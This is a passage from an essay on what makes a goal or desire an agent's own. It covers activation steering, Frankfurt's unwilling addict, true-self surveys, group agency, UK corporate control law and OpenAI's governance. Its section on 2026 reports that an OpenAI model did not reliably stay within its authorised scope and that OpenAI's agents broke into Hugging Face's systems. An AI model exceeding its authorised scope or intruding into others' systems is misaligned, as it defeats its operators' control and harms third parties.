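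For the agent that buys vegetables, an investigator could compare activations from runs where the prompt assigns the goal of saving money with activations from runs where it doesn't. They could then remove the difference from the activations in ordinary runs and see whether the agent starts buying from local farms. If it does, and it can still compare prices correctly, a goal of saving money was probably influencing its orders in the conditions tested. Adding the difference would be less informative, because it might make an agent buy from abroad even if that agent had never tried to save money. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that a vector can change a model's answer without recreating a state that the model reaches on its own.

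## Which of a person's conflicting desires counts as the person's own

Suppose that for one afternoon a doctor could remove a heroin addict's craving, much as researchers subtract a vector from a model's activations. If the addict then stopped looking for heroin, the craving had probably been governing what he did. But if he had been telling the doctor for years that he hates the craving and wishes it would go away, then in a sense it governed him without being his own.

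In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous the case of the *unwilling addict*, who wants the drug, also wants to stay off it, and always ends up taking it. The craving persists and determines what the addict does, but the addict sides with the desire to stay off the drug. Flanagan, in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, describes having lived this way. He sincerely told himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, but he used again and again.

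### Wanting to want

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take heroin. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt uses *will* for whichever desire succeeds in producing action, and *second-order volition* for a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. The doctor does not want to act on the craving, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

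For Frankfurt, a person *identifies* with one desire and disowns another through second-order volitions. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stay off the drug. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on, and with a *willing addict*, who is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The willing addict's approval resembles the standby control described earlier, because the craving produces the same behaviour without the approval.

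An observer who saw the unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton take heroin every day couldn't tell them apart. One way to distinguish them is to offer each a pill that would permanently end the craving. The unwilling addict should take it and the willing addict should refuse. The wanton has no preference about his desires, though he might take the pill for some other reason.

The unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving may also control some of what he does. It may be why he deletes his dealer's number, even though he finds it again two days later. If the wish affected only what he told his doctor, he might just be saying what the doctor wanted to hear.

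### Why a higher desire should have authority

Suppose a woman's parents taught her that rest is laziness. On Sundays she wants to lie in the garden, and she wishes she didn't. Her wish is a second-order volition, so Frankfurt's theory seems to count it as hers and the desire to rest as foreign. But she may have absorbed the wish from her parents without examining it. If the wish counts as hers only when a third-order desire endorses it, that desire needs endorsing too, and so on without end. If it needs no endorsement, it is unclear why a second-order desire should have special authority, since it is only one more desire.

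Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series without stopping arbitrarily by committing to a desire *wholeheartedly*. Someone who checks a sum twice and gets the same answer may stop because she is confident a third check would agree. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting when she has no remaining conflict about where she stands and no reason to expect more reflection to change her mind. This explains why people don't need infinitely many desires. It is less convincing as an account of authority, because a strict enough upbringing could leave the woman wholehearted about never resting.

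Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account in 1975 on the grounds that people who deliberate mostly ask which action is worth doing, and seldom ask which desire they would like to have. He therefore distinguished what someone merely wants from what she *values*. A mother may have an urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, but she sees nothing good in doing it. Her values have authority because they are her view of what is worth doing. Watson later conceded that a person can throw himself into something he doesn't think is best, such as a risky love affair, without feeling that an outside force is moving him.

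Michael Bratman appeals to plans and policies to explain which desires count as a person's own. A man who resents a colleague might adopt a policy of giving his resentment no weight when he decides whom to promote. Policies like this organize his life over time, because they let him rely on what he will do next month and finish what he started last year. Bratman thinks this role gives them authority, so no higher desire has to approve them. But a man can keep to a policy out of inertia long after he has stopped caring about its purpose.

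David Velleman asks what the person contributes to an action. On the usual account, a desire and a belief cause a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but they argue and part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. The resolution caused the remarks, but he doesn't seem to have been fully in charge of them.

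Velleman argues that one motive plays the role of the agent: the desire to act in accordance with reasons. It adds its force to whichever other motive has the best reasons behind it. A person can step back from any other desire and ask whether to act on it, but stepping back from this one would mean looking for reasons, which is what this desire moves them to do. This neatly stops the regress, but it still relies heavily on the person's judgement about which reasons are good, and that judgement can be terrible.

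### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, the boy Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to report Jim and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two men hunting for runaways ask about his companion on the raft, Huck finds he can't go through with it, and he lies. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

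In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck lies to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though he thinks reporting him is right. Huck would probably have taken a pill that let him turn Jim in. If so, Frankfurt's theory implies that the impulse to protect Jim is as foreign to Huck as the craving is to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Watson's original account seems to imply the same, because Huck thinks he should report Jim. Yet many readers think the lie shows Huck at his best.

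The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defends these readers. On her interpretation, Huck has spent so long talking with Jim that he has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he never puts this into words. That perception stops him. He responds to a good moral reason without recognising it as one, so he deserves credit for his action, which expresses something he deeply cares about.

Arpaly's reading depends on why Huck lied. If he would have been just as reluctant to report a stolen pig, he was probably just squeamish about informing on people. If he would have reported the pig without reluctance, her reading becomes more plausible.

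A defender of Frankfurt could accept all of this and say that Huck has a good heart that he hasn't yet made his own. This reply isn't absurd, but it separates owning a desire from deserving credit for acting on it. It also makes ownership less important, since credit and blame are a large part of why people ask whose desire it was.

### Bargains with later selves

The unwilling addict wants two things at once. Many people instead want one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday, and are sincere both times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by how people discount rewards that lie in the future. In his model, a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of

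$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $k$ measures the person's impatience. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. Value falls steeply over the first few days and more gently after that.

Suppose Tom can drink at a party on Friday evening, which is worth 60 to him at the time. If he stays sober, he will play well in a match on Saturday evening, which is worth 100. With $k=1$, the two options compare as follows.

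| When Tom compares them | Value of drinking | Value of playing well | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | 12 | 16.7 | Playing well |
| Thursday evening | 30 | 33.3 | Playing well |
| Friday morning | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Friday evening | 60 | 50 | Drinking |

Tom's preference reverses between Monday and Friday only because the party gets closer. He learns nothing new, and the rewards stay the same size. His preference would not reverse if he discounted at a constant rate. If each day of delay halved a reward's value, for example, drinking would be worth 1.2 times as much as playing well whenever he compared them.

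Changes of mind like Tom's don't prove that the formula is right. He may want a drink on Friday because he can smell it and his friends are drinking. The formula predicts that he will already prefer drinking by Friday lunchtime, so someone could test it by asking him then, at work. If he is determined to stay sober until he sees the bottle, the sight of it probably matters more than the time.

Ainslie thinks of a person as a succession of *interests*, each of which is in control for a while and has to deal with the ones that come later. On Monday, when Tom's interest in the match is in control, he can bind his later self by arranging to drive his friends home from the party. Otherwise, he has to bargain with his later selves. He can't negotiate with them directly, but he can treat what he does this Friday as a sign of what he will do on similar nights. Suppose he expects tonight's choice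 to set the pattern for ten Fridays. At the party, the total value of drinking on all ten is about 82.5 and that of playing well after all ten is about 85.2, so he stays sober. With only six Fridays at stake, he would still drink.

Ainslie believes that willpower largely consists of bargains like this. They are fragile, because Tom stays sober only as long as he expects his later selves to do the same, and one lapse weakens that expectation. He also has a reason to look for exceptions, such as a birthday, that would let him drink tonight without setting a precedent for ordinary Fridays. The hungry and thirsty mice described earlier also pursued their goals in turn, but nothing in that experiment suggests that a mouse ate in a way meant to limit its later drinking.

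On this picture, no interest is Tom's own from the start. His interest in playing well has a strategic advantage because it benefits when he treats many Fridays alike, but that is no reason to count it as his own. Frankfurt would ask which interest Tom sides with. Ainslie could answer that taking sides is another move in the bargaining, since Tom has more to lose from a lapse once he announces that he is a serious athlete.

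### Whether a desire can scheme

Describing a person's interests as bargaining with each other suggests that the person contains several agents, much as coalitional agency treats an agent's goals as agents themselves. Suppose a woman who is trying to save money is tempted to order a pizza quickly, before she can think about the price. It is as if her desire for pizza were hiding the price from her desire to save.

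Some people who have studied the brain think this is misleading. In their view, a person has one planning system that works on different goals in turn, so human subagency is mostly *sequential*. Many drives can compete at once, but planning several steps ahead takes most of the system. By this account, the woman's desire for pizza has no plan. Thinking about the price is unpleasant, so her attention drifts away from it, and ordering quickly has spared her that feeling before. If anyone schemed, it was the woman herself, while pizza was her main goal. Supporters admit that the evidence from neuroscience is indirect.

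Self-deception is the main difficulty for those who doubt that people have inner agents. People often seek status, sometimes with remarkable ingenuity, while sincerely believing that they have a nobler purpose. Those who believe in inner agents take this as evidence of goals that work against each other in the background. Skeptics reply that simple associations, if they have had years to form, can produce clever-looking results without any reasoning.

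The two sides partly disagree about words, since one of them reserves "agent" for something that models the future and plans. The factual question is whether a desire can find a new route to its object while the person is thinking about something else. Suppose a smoker's usual shop closes. If he finds himself outside another shop, on a street he has never had reason to visit, and doesn't remember deciding to go there, something more than an old association may have been at work. He could also have made a plan and forgotten it, so someone would have to ask him about his thoughts along the way. If he has to sit down and think about where to buy cigarettes, that fits the sequential view.

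Ainslie's account of bargaining is compatible with the sequential view, because the same planner can serve each of the competing interests in turn. This makes it harder to treat the unwilling addict's craving as foreign to him. When he persuades a friend to lend him money for heroin, he uses the same knowledge and charm as when he gets a place at a clinic. But that doesn't prove the craving is his own, because two agents could use the same abilities to pursue different goals.

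### The true self and the observer's values

Philosophers tend to support their theories with cases like the addict and Huck Finn, and expect readers to agree about which desire is really the person's own. Experiments suggest that readers' answers depend heavily on which desire they approve of.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave each of 54 students one of two stories about a man who wishes he could get rid of some of his feelings. In one story, he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to act in ways that foster discrimination. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels drawn towards equality. The students rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

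| Statement about the man | Drawn to equality | Drawn to discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |

The students thought the man's feelings were about equally strong in both stories, and he rejects them in both. But they were more willing to count the feelings as his values and his true self when the feelings were good.

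Judgements of weakness of will follow a similar pattern. In another of the experiments, 139 people read about a criminal who acts against his own decision. In one example, an assassin decides to quit but then kills for money. In another, he decides to carry on but then feels that killing is wrong and looks for other work. On a scale where 9 meant strong agreement that the man showed weakness of will, people gave a rating of 5.73 when he did wrong and 2.74 when he did right.

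Newman and colleagues argue that both results come from a belief that everyone has a good true self deep down, which means that acting well can't be a failure to be oneself. This explanation seems only partly right. Controlling statistically for ratings of the man's true self, feelings and beliefs reduced the story's effect on what he was said to value by about a third. The corresponding adjustment in the assassin study reduced the effect on weakness of will by less than a tenth. In a further experiment with 570 people, the researchers described a man as either good or evil at his core before telling the story. This changed people's judgements in the expected direction overall, but had almost no effect on whether they thought he valued discrimination.

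People seem to consistently attribute changes for the better to a person's true self more than changes for the worse. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two earlier studies with 803 Americans, who read about people who had changed. Participants rated how much each change reflected the true self on a 9-point scale, giving changes for the better 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23. There were exceptions, such as a story about a boss, where people were more likely to attribute a change for the worse to the true self.

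The ratings also varied with participants' politics. Liberals rated changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, 6.11 on average, and changes in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious, 4.89. Conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63, respectively. These stories describe people who changed over time, so they are less direct evidence about someone who has conflicting desires at the same time.

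People think an addict's craving for heroin isn't really hers, and Frankfurt's explanation is that she rejects it. Knobe (2024) draws on research of this kind to dispute that explanation in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*. He describes Sandra, who feels a deep aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it. Few people would say her aversion is foreign to her, although she rejects it just as the addict rejects her craving. Because people's approval of the aversion could influence that judgment, he also imagines a student who longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another. He says most people would see the longing as the truer desire, the opposite of what Frankfurt's theory suggests.

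Knobe gives no figures for the student, and other evidence suggests any preference for unreflective desires is small. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* describes four experiments in which American adults judged what someone in conflict truly preferred. In the first, with about 1,200 people, the person's "gut" favoured one option and their "head" favoured the other. Its supplemental online materials report that whether an action was bad or neutral affected the answers about five times as much as whether the gut or the head favoured it. When the gut favoured taking a drug, 46% said the head revealed the true preference, compared with 21% when the head favoured taking it.

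People don't seem to notice that they judge this way. In a follow-up with 200 people, just over half said that gut instinct generally reveals a person's true preference in moral decisions, and only about one in nine said that whatever is good or right does. The experiments in *Deciding to be authentic* also linked authenticity to intuition. This link may be partly cultural, since other researchers found that people from Eastern cultures thought deliberate choices reflected the true self more accurately.

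These survey findings weaken the support Frankfurt's theory gets from the example of the unwilling addict, since readers who disapprove of heroin would probably side with the addict's better desire whatever he thought of it. The same doubt applies to Arpaly's use of Huck, because nearly all her readers are glad that he lied. The findings don't refute Frankfurt, though, because he wanted to know what makes a desire someone's own, and a survey of what people believe can't settle that.

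In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) asked 235 people to rate how much a man had changed as a person, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 74 if he had become addicted to drugs and 65 if he had recovered. Later experiments in the series linked such judgements mainly to moral decline, which people saw as a departure from a good true self. A wife who says that her husband's drug use "isn't really him" may therefore be expressing her disapproval, or her hope, more than anything she has observed about his desires. Similarly, liberals and conservatives both tend to blame a person's surroundings when they explain why that person supports the other side.

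The wife could find out more by asking her husband whether he would take the pill, and by seeing whether he keeps his appointments at the clinic. People who disagree about drugs could still agree on these facts, but that may not be enough for them to agree on which desire is his own. In one study that Newman and colleagues describe, liberals and conservatives read the same account of a man who wants to sleep with other men but believes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that this belief was not part of his true self, while conservatives tended to say that it was.

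## Who and what governs an organisation

A person with conflicting desires is still a single agent, but when the directors of a theatre disagree about its future, it is less clear that the theatre itself wants anything, as opposed to the people who run it.

### Whether a group has goals of its own

An organisation can easily have a goal in the thin sense used so far. If a theatre keeps its ticket sales near a target for fifty years while its entire staff changes, the theatre is acting to maintain a state of affairs. But saying so may just be shorthand for what a series of people wanted and did.

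List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organisations are often agents in their own right. On his account, an intentional agent has beliefs and goals, and can act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Economists explain firms as agents and political scientists explain states as agents, and List thinks they couldn't make sense of either otherwise. He argues that if our best explanations can't do without something, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. People who happen to be walking down the same street don't qualify as an agent, and neither do workers on strike, whose individual aims explain what they do. Members of a group agent can disagree and even struggle for power, as long as the group's behaviour still needs explaining at the level of the group.

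List and Philip Pettit argue that the members' goals do not explain enough, using a case that needs only three people. Suppose the theatre's directors agree that it should tour abroad if, and only if, it can afford to (*p*) and would find an audience (*q*).

| Director | Can afford it (*p*) | Would find an audience (*q*) | Should tour (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
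| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board followed the majority on every question, it would hold that both conditions are met and that the theatre should stay at home, which contradicts its own policy. It therefore has to overrule the majority on at least one question. If it votes only on the two conditions, the theatre goes on tour although two of its three directors are against it. If it votes only on the tour, the theatre stays at home. If there were a third condition and each director rejected a different one, all three conditions would pass by two votes to one, and voting on the conditions would commit the theatre to a tour that every director opposes.

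List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the four conditions that no procedure can satisfy together when the questions are logically connected:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's views also come out complete and consistent.
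- *Anonymity*: every member's views count equally.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

A group has to give up one of these. It could require a larger majority, but three connected questions need more than two-thirds of the votes to guarantee consistency. Here that means all three directors, so the board would have no view on any of the questions. It could hope that its members' opinions line up from left to right, but they often don't. It could give one director's views extra weight, but it would then ignore some of what the others know. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, for example by letting the votes on the conditions decide whether the tour goes ahead. The same three directors, with the same beliefs, can then approve the tour under one procedure and reject it under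 another. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't be reduced to those of its members.

Moen objects that this assumes the directors vote honestly. Bea believes that the theatre can afford a tour, but she doesn't want to play to empty seats. If the board votes only on the conditions, she can stop the tour by voting that it is unaffordable. If Carl votes dishonestly on the other condition, the minutes will record that the theatre can't afford a tour and wouldn't find an audience, when two of the three directors believe the opposite in each case. The board's errors are hard to explain if we treat it as an agent with beliefs of its own, but easy to explain if we know what Bea and Carl wanted. Moen therefore thinks we should drop group agency from our explanations. He adds that no voting procedure can rule out such tactics in general.

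In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) object instead that List and Pettit's conditions neither describe how groups form judgements nor set a standard that groups ought to meet. A real board would probably talk first, and Carl might look at the accounts and change his mind.

These objections weaken the claim that the voting example forces us to believe in group agents. Moen's objection applies best when members care mainly about the result, and less well to, say, judges who care about the reasons they publish. But even if there is no group mind, the procedure affects the outcome, just as the room's temperature depended on how the heater and the cooler interacted. Changing either Bea's preference or the order of the votes could change whether the theatre tours, so an investigator who wants to know what governs the theatre should test both.

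### Stated goals and working goals

According to its charter, the theatre exists to bring drama to the whole town. In 1961, the sociologist Charles Perrow called aims like this *official goals*, the general purposes found in an organisation's charter, annual reports and speeches. He contrasted them with *operative goals*, the ends it actually pursues through its policies. If the theatre spends its money on gala nights for donors and cancels its school performances whenever funds are short, pleasing donors is one of its operative goals.

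Official goals are usually too vague to settle a conflict. A theatre's goal of "drama for the whole town" doesn't determine whether to cut ticket prices or repair the roof. Perrow thought that whoever is in charge of the most critical task at the time tends to make such choices. In his account of American hospitals, trustees dominate while a hospital most needs money and public acceptance, doctors dominate when medical skill matters most, and administrators gain power as the work becomes harder to coordinate. The hospital's official goal of caring for the sick could stay the same throughout.

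Budgets are useful but imperfect evidence of an organisation's operative goals. A theatre may spend ten times as much on heating as on new plays because heating is expensive. Changes in each item when income falls are more informative, and it is more informative still to see whether spending changes after the board rewrites the charter. If spending stays the same, the old charter probably wasn't governing it.

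In a 1963 book on how firms behave, Richard Cyert and James March doubted that a firm needs an agreed set of goals. They described it as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and others, who bargain over what the firm will do and accept pay, policies or promises in return for taking part. The bargains are never fully consistent. Cyert and March argued that firms still function partly because each department works on its own problem, partly because firms look for results that are good enough, and partly because they attend to conflicting goals one after another. A factory pressed both to keep production steady and to fill customers' special orders may do one and then the other.

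Suppose the theatre wants to fill 70% of its seats and stage four new plays a year. When sales fall to 55%, it puts on musicals. When sales recover, someone notices that it has staged only one new play, and it commissions three more. In a good year it has enough money for both, which hides the conflict. Cyert and March called such spare resources *organisational slack*.

This resembles how the hungry and thirsty mice alternated, except that a missed target triggers the switch. Observing a firm briefly would be just as misleading. Chin and colleagues argue that one way a group can lose control is by being unable to come together and choose goals, but if Cyert and March are right, many successful firms have never fully come together.

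### Who directs the directors

Courts and accountants must decide who controls an organisation, because somebody has to pay a debt or sign the accounts. They have developed procedures for doing so.

UK company law has a test for people who run a company from outside its board. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a *shadow director* is someone whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. A court can apply the test in four steps:

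1. Identify the company's directors, including anyone who does the job under another title.
2. Find out what instructions the outsider gave, and whether the directors regularly acted on them.
3. Check that this was true of the whole board or, as the judge in *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* put it in 2004, at least "a consistent majority" of it.
4. Rule out the exceptions. Professional advice doesn't make a lawyer a shadow director, and neither do instructions given under a statutory power or a minister's official guidance make their authors shadow directors. For some purposes, a parent company is also exempt when its subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions.

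The Deverell case concerned how much control an outsider must have to count as a shadow director. Vistra's *The Deverell case* quotes the trial judge, who required a subservient board that exercises no substantial judgement of its own. The Court of Appeal took a broader view. According to the summary of *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, a shadow director needs real influence, particularly over governance and finance, but not necessarily over everything the company does.

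Suppose a donor emails the theatre's directors before every meeting, and they follow her instructions on budgets and appointments but ignore her views on costumes. She would probably count as a shadow director. Having a strong interest in a company and doing business with it isn't enough to make someone a shadow director. The National Law Review describes a case in which a company sued Mr Naggar, a director of its holding company, after two clients he had introduced defaulted. The court held that he was not one.

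The word "accustomed" makes this a test of habit, which can mislead. If the donor and the directors always wanted the same things, the directors would seem to be obeying her even if they were making their own decisions. The useful evidence comes from occasions when the directors had other plans and changed them after her email. The test also misses people who never have to give instructions, such as the factory owner whose wishes the councillors anticipated.

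Accountants look at what a party could do. Under IFRS 10, a standard that the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2011, a company must generally include in its accounts any business it controls. Suppose a media group owns 48% of the shares in a ticket-selling business, and thousands of small investors own the rest, none with more than 1%. The group's accountant would work through the following steps:

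1. Identify the activities that most affect the business's returns, such as setting its fees and choosing its managers.
2. Find out who has existing rights that allow them to direct those activities. This is *power*, and it counts even if nobody uses it.
3. Check whether that party's own *returns* vary with how well the business does.
4. Check the *link* between the two, by asking whether the party can use its power to affect its own returns or is acting for somebody else.

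The media group has no majority, but almost all the small investors would have to organise against it to outvote it, so it very likely has power. Because it also receives nearly half the profits and answers to no one else for how it votes, it controls the business.

Other parties fail different steps of the test for control. A bank may have the right to veto the sale of the head office, but this right only protects its loan and doesn't let it run anything. A management firm may make all the daily decisions for an ordinary fee, but if the owner can dismiss the firm at any time, the firm exercises its power as the owner's agent.

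The two tests can pick out different people in the same company. A majority owner who never interferes has control under IFRS 10, while the shadow director may be a friend of the board who owns no shares. Neither test measures how far either person's goals govern what the company does. Control under IFRS 10 is a yes-or-no question, so a majority owner who never interferes and one who intervenes every day both count as having control.

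### Whose acts are the company's

A company can act only through people, so courts need rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* (1995), Lord Hoffmann said that there is "in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. A court that takes this view can attribute an act to a company without deciding whether List or Moen is right.

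For crimes that require a guilty state of mind, English courts have traditionally looked for the company's *directing mind and will*. The phrase comes from a 1915 case about a ship that ran aground after its engines failed. Its best-known application is *Tesco v Nattrass*, in which a shop manager failed to notice that his shop had run out of washing powder at the advertised discount. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not the company, so his failure could not be attributed to Tesco.

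A prosecutor using this test has to find out who holds the company's powers under its constitution, whether the board has delegated the relevant function, and whether the accused person had full discretion over it. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, a director or senior officer isn't automatically the directing mind for every purpose. This makes large companies harder to convict than small ones. The sole owner of a shop is plainly the company's directing mind, but a bank executive who arranges a dishonest deal may need approval from a board that knows nothing about the dishonesty.

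In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann set out a more flexible procedure with three stages. A court first looks at the company's own rules, under which, for instance, a vote of the board counts as the company's decision. It then looks at the general rules that make a company responsible for its agents and employees. If neither fits the law in question, the court asks whose act or knowledge that law was meant to cover. Two of Meridian's investment managers had used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company as part of a takeover scheme. The law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew about it, but Meridian's board didn't know. A disclosure rule that covered only the board's knowledge would reward companies whose boards paid no attention, so the knowledge of the manager who bought the shares counted as Meridian's.

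The answer therefore depends on the purpose of the rule, and the same manager might count as the company under one law but not another. Critics writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) complain that this makes cases unpredictable. They contrast it with the approach of another judge, Lord Sumption, who wanted rules that apply mostly the same way in every context.

Parliament has since added a broader basis for holding organisations criminally liable. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. Section 250 replaces a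 similar rule from a 2023 law, which covered only economic crimes, with one that covers all offences. An organisation is not liable in this way if all the conduct took place abroad and would not have been an offence if the organisation itself had carried it out.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 300 shops, and an employee whose job includes keeping records of where its meat comes from falsifies them.

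| Who falsifies the records | Directing mind? | Senior manager? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director with full discretion over buying | Yes | Yes |
| Head of buying, who needs the board's approval for major decisions | Probably not | Probably |
| Manager of one shop | No | Probably not |

The new rule mainly affects the middle row. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that what counts is a person's real influence on decisions, whatever their job title. Prosecutors don't have to show that the organisation authorised the crime or knew about it. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that good procedures for preventing crime are no defence. Prosecutors can still use the older test instead.

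A company can even be guilty when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Whether an act legally counts as the company's is therefore a separate question from whether it served the company's goals. Falsifying the records may count as the supermarket's act even though all its goals, official and operative, required accurate ones.

### OpenAI's five days

In November 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a charity that controlled a profit-making business. Microsoft had invested heavily in the business, but the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive and was bound to pursue its mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening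 to leave unless he came back and the directors resigned. Within five days OpenAI agreed to reinstate him under a mostly new board.

OpenAI is American, so the British and international tests apply to it only as an exercise. Under them, the dismissal was OpenAI's act, because its rules gave that decision to the board. Microsoft's returns depended on the business, but it could neither appoint directors nor instruct them, so it did not meet the second step of the accountants' test. It wasn't a shadow director either. The board told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about the dismissal only just before announcing it, which suggests that the board was not accustomed to following Microsoft's instructions.

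The board therefore had formal authority and used it, but the conflict showed that this authority depended on people the board couldn't command. Like the director whose only accountant wanted Fridays off, the board needed people who were free to leave. It could remove the chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and without them there would have been little left to govern.

The employees' wishes affected the decision to reinstate Altman, since he would probably not have returned if they had been indifferent to his dismissal. But this shows only that they could block a decision, not whose goals determined what OpenAI researched or sold, so it would be going too far to say that the staff, or Microsoft, had been running the company all along. The letter is also poor evidence of what the employees wanted. Some may have signed out of loyalty, some because they thought the mission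 needed Altman, and some because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Once 600 colleagues had signed, the rest had a reason to sign whatever they thought. The old board didn't lose everything, since Altman came back without his board seat and accepted an investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the affair.

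In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%, but kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. Under the accountants' procedure, that right gives the Foundation power, the shares give it variable returns, and it isn't acting as anyone's agent, so it probably controls the company despite its minority stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

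None of this changed the dependence on staff that decided the outcome in 2023, because the Foundation can't make them stay either. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If they wanted to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of them would have to dismiss themselves. As long as the same people hold both positions, the Foundation's power over the company resembles a standby control that nobody has seen operate.

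### Two decisions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its policy on what precautions its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Seven months later, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

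These decisions don't establish that commercial goals had come to govern Anthropic or that safety governed OpenAI, because each also fits the opposite account. A company that cared only about safety might refuse to pause if it expected less careful rivals to take the lead, and one that cared only about revenue might hold back a model that exceeded its instructions because customers wouldn't trust it. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and by September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), a senator was investigating.

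Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that safety or commercial success governs OpenAI's releases. She expects a company governed by safety to shelve a model like this 90% of the time, and one governed by commercial success to do so 60% of the time. After hearing the news, the probability she gives to safety should be

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6$$

So her probability rises only from 50% to 60%. If she had expected the commercial company to shelve the model just 10% of the time, it would have risen to 90%. The size of the increase depends mostly on what a company with the other goal would have done, and she can't learn that from the decision itself.

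The two decisions also differ in that OpenAI held back a particular product, whereas Anthropic changed a rule about its future conduct. Dropping a pledge changes behaviour only if the pledge was affecting it, just as turning the cooler's dial makes no difference on a mild day. Even if the pledge never caused a pause, it may have led staff to build safeguards early to avoid one. Checking this would require looking at how Anthropic's spending on safeguards changed after February.

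Comparing a different pair of decisions would give the opposite result. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, although it had given up its pledge. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its most dangerous abilities. Cyert and March would predict roughly this behaviour, since a company that has just had a serious security failure attends to security, then returns to its other targets once the problem seems under control.

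Better evidence would come from cases where the two goals favour different decisions. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and its safeguards were still inadequate, its stated reason for not pausing would no longer apply. If a rival released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI's test results stayed the same, OpenAI would have a stronger commercial reason to release its own but no stronger safety reason to wait. Even these cases would change only the pressure on a company, not its goals. Replacing the people who hold the goals would come closer to changing the goals themselves, but OpenAI's change of chief executive in 2023 lasted only five days, too short to show whether its product decisions would have changed.

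## When a machine counts as an agent

Company law sets out whose acts count as a company's. No such rules exist for heaters, robot vacuum cleaners or language models, although people often talk as if these machines wanted things. A heater has a goal in the thin sense used so far, because it acts to bring the air to a set temperature. It also counts as an agent under some of the leading criteria, but not under others.

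### Predicting a system from its goals

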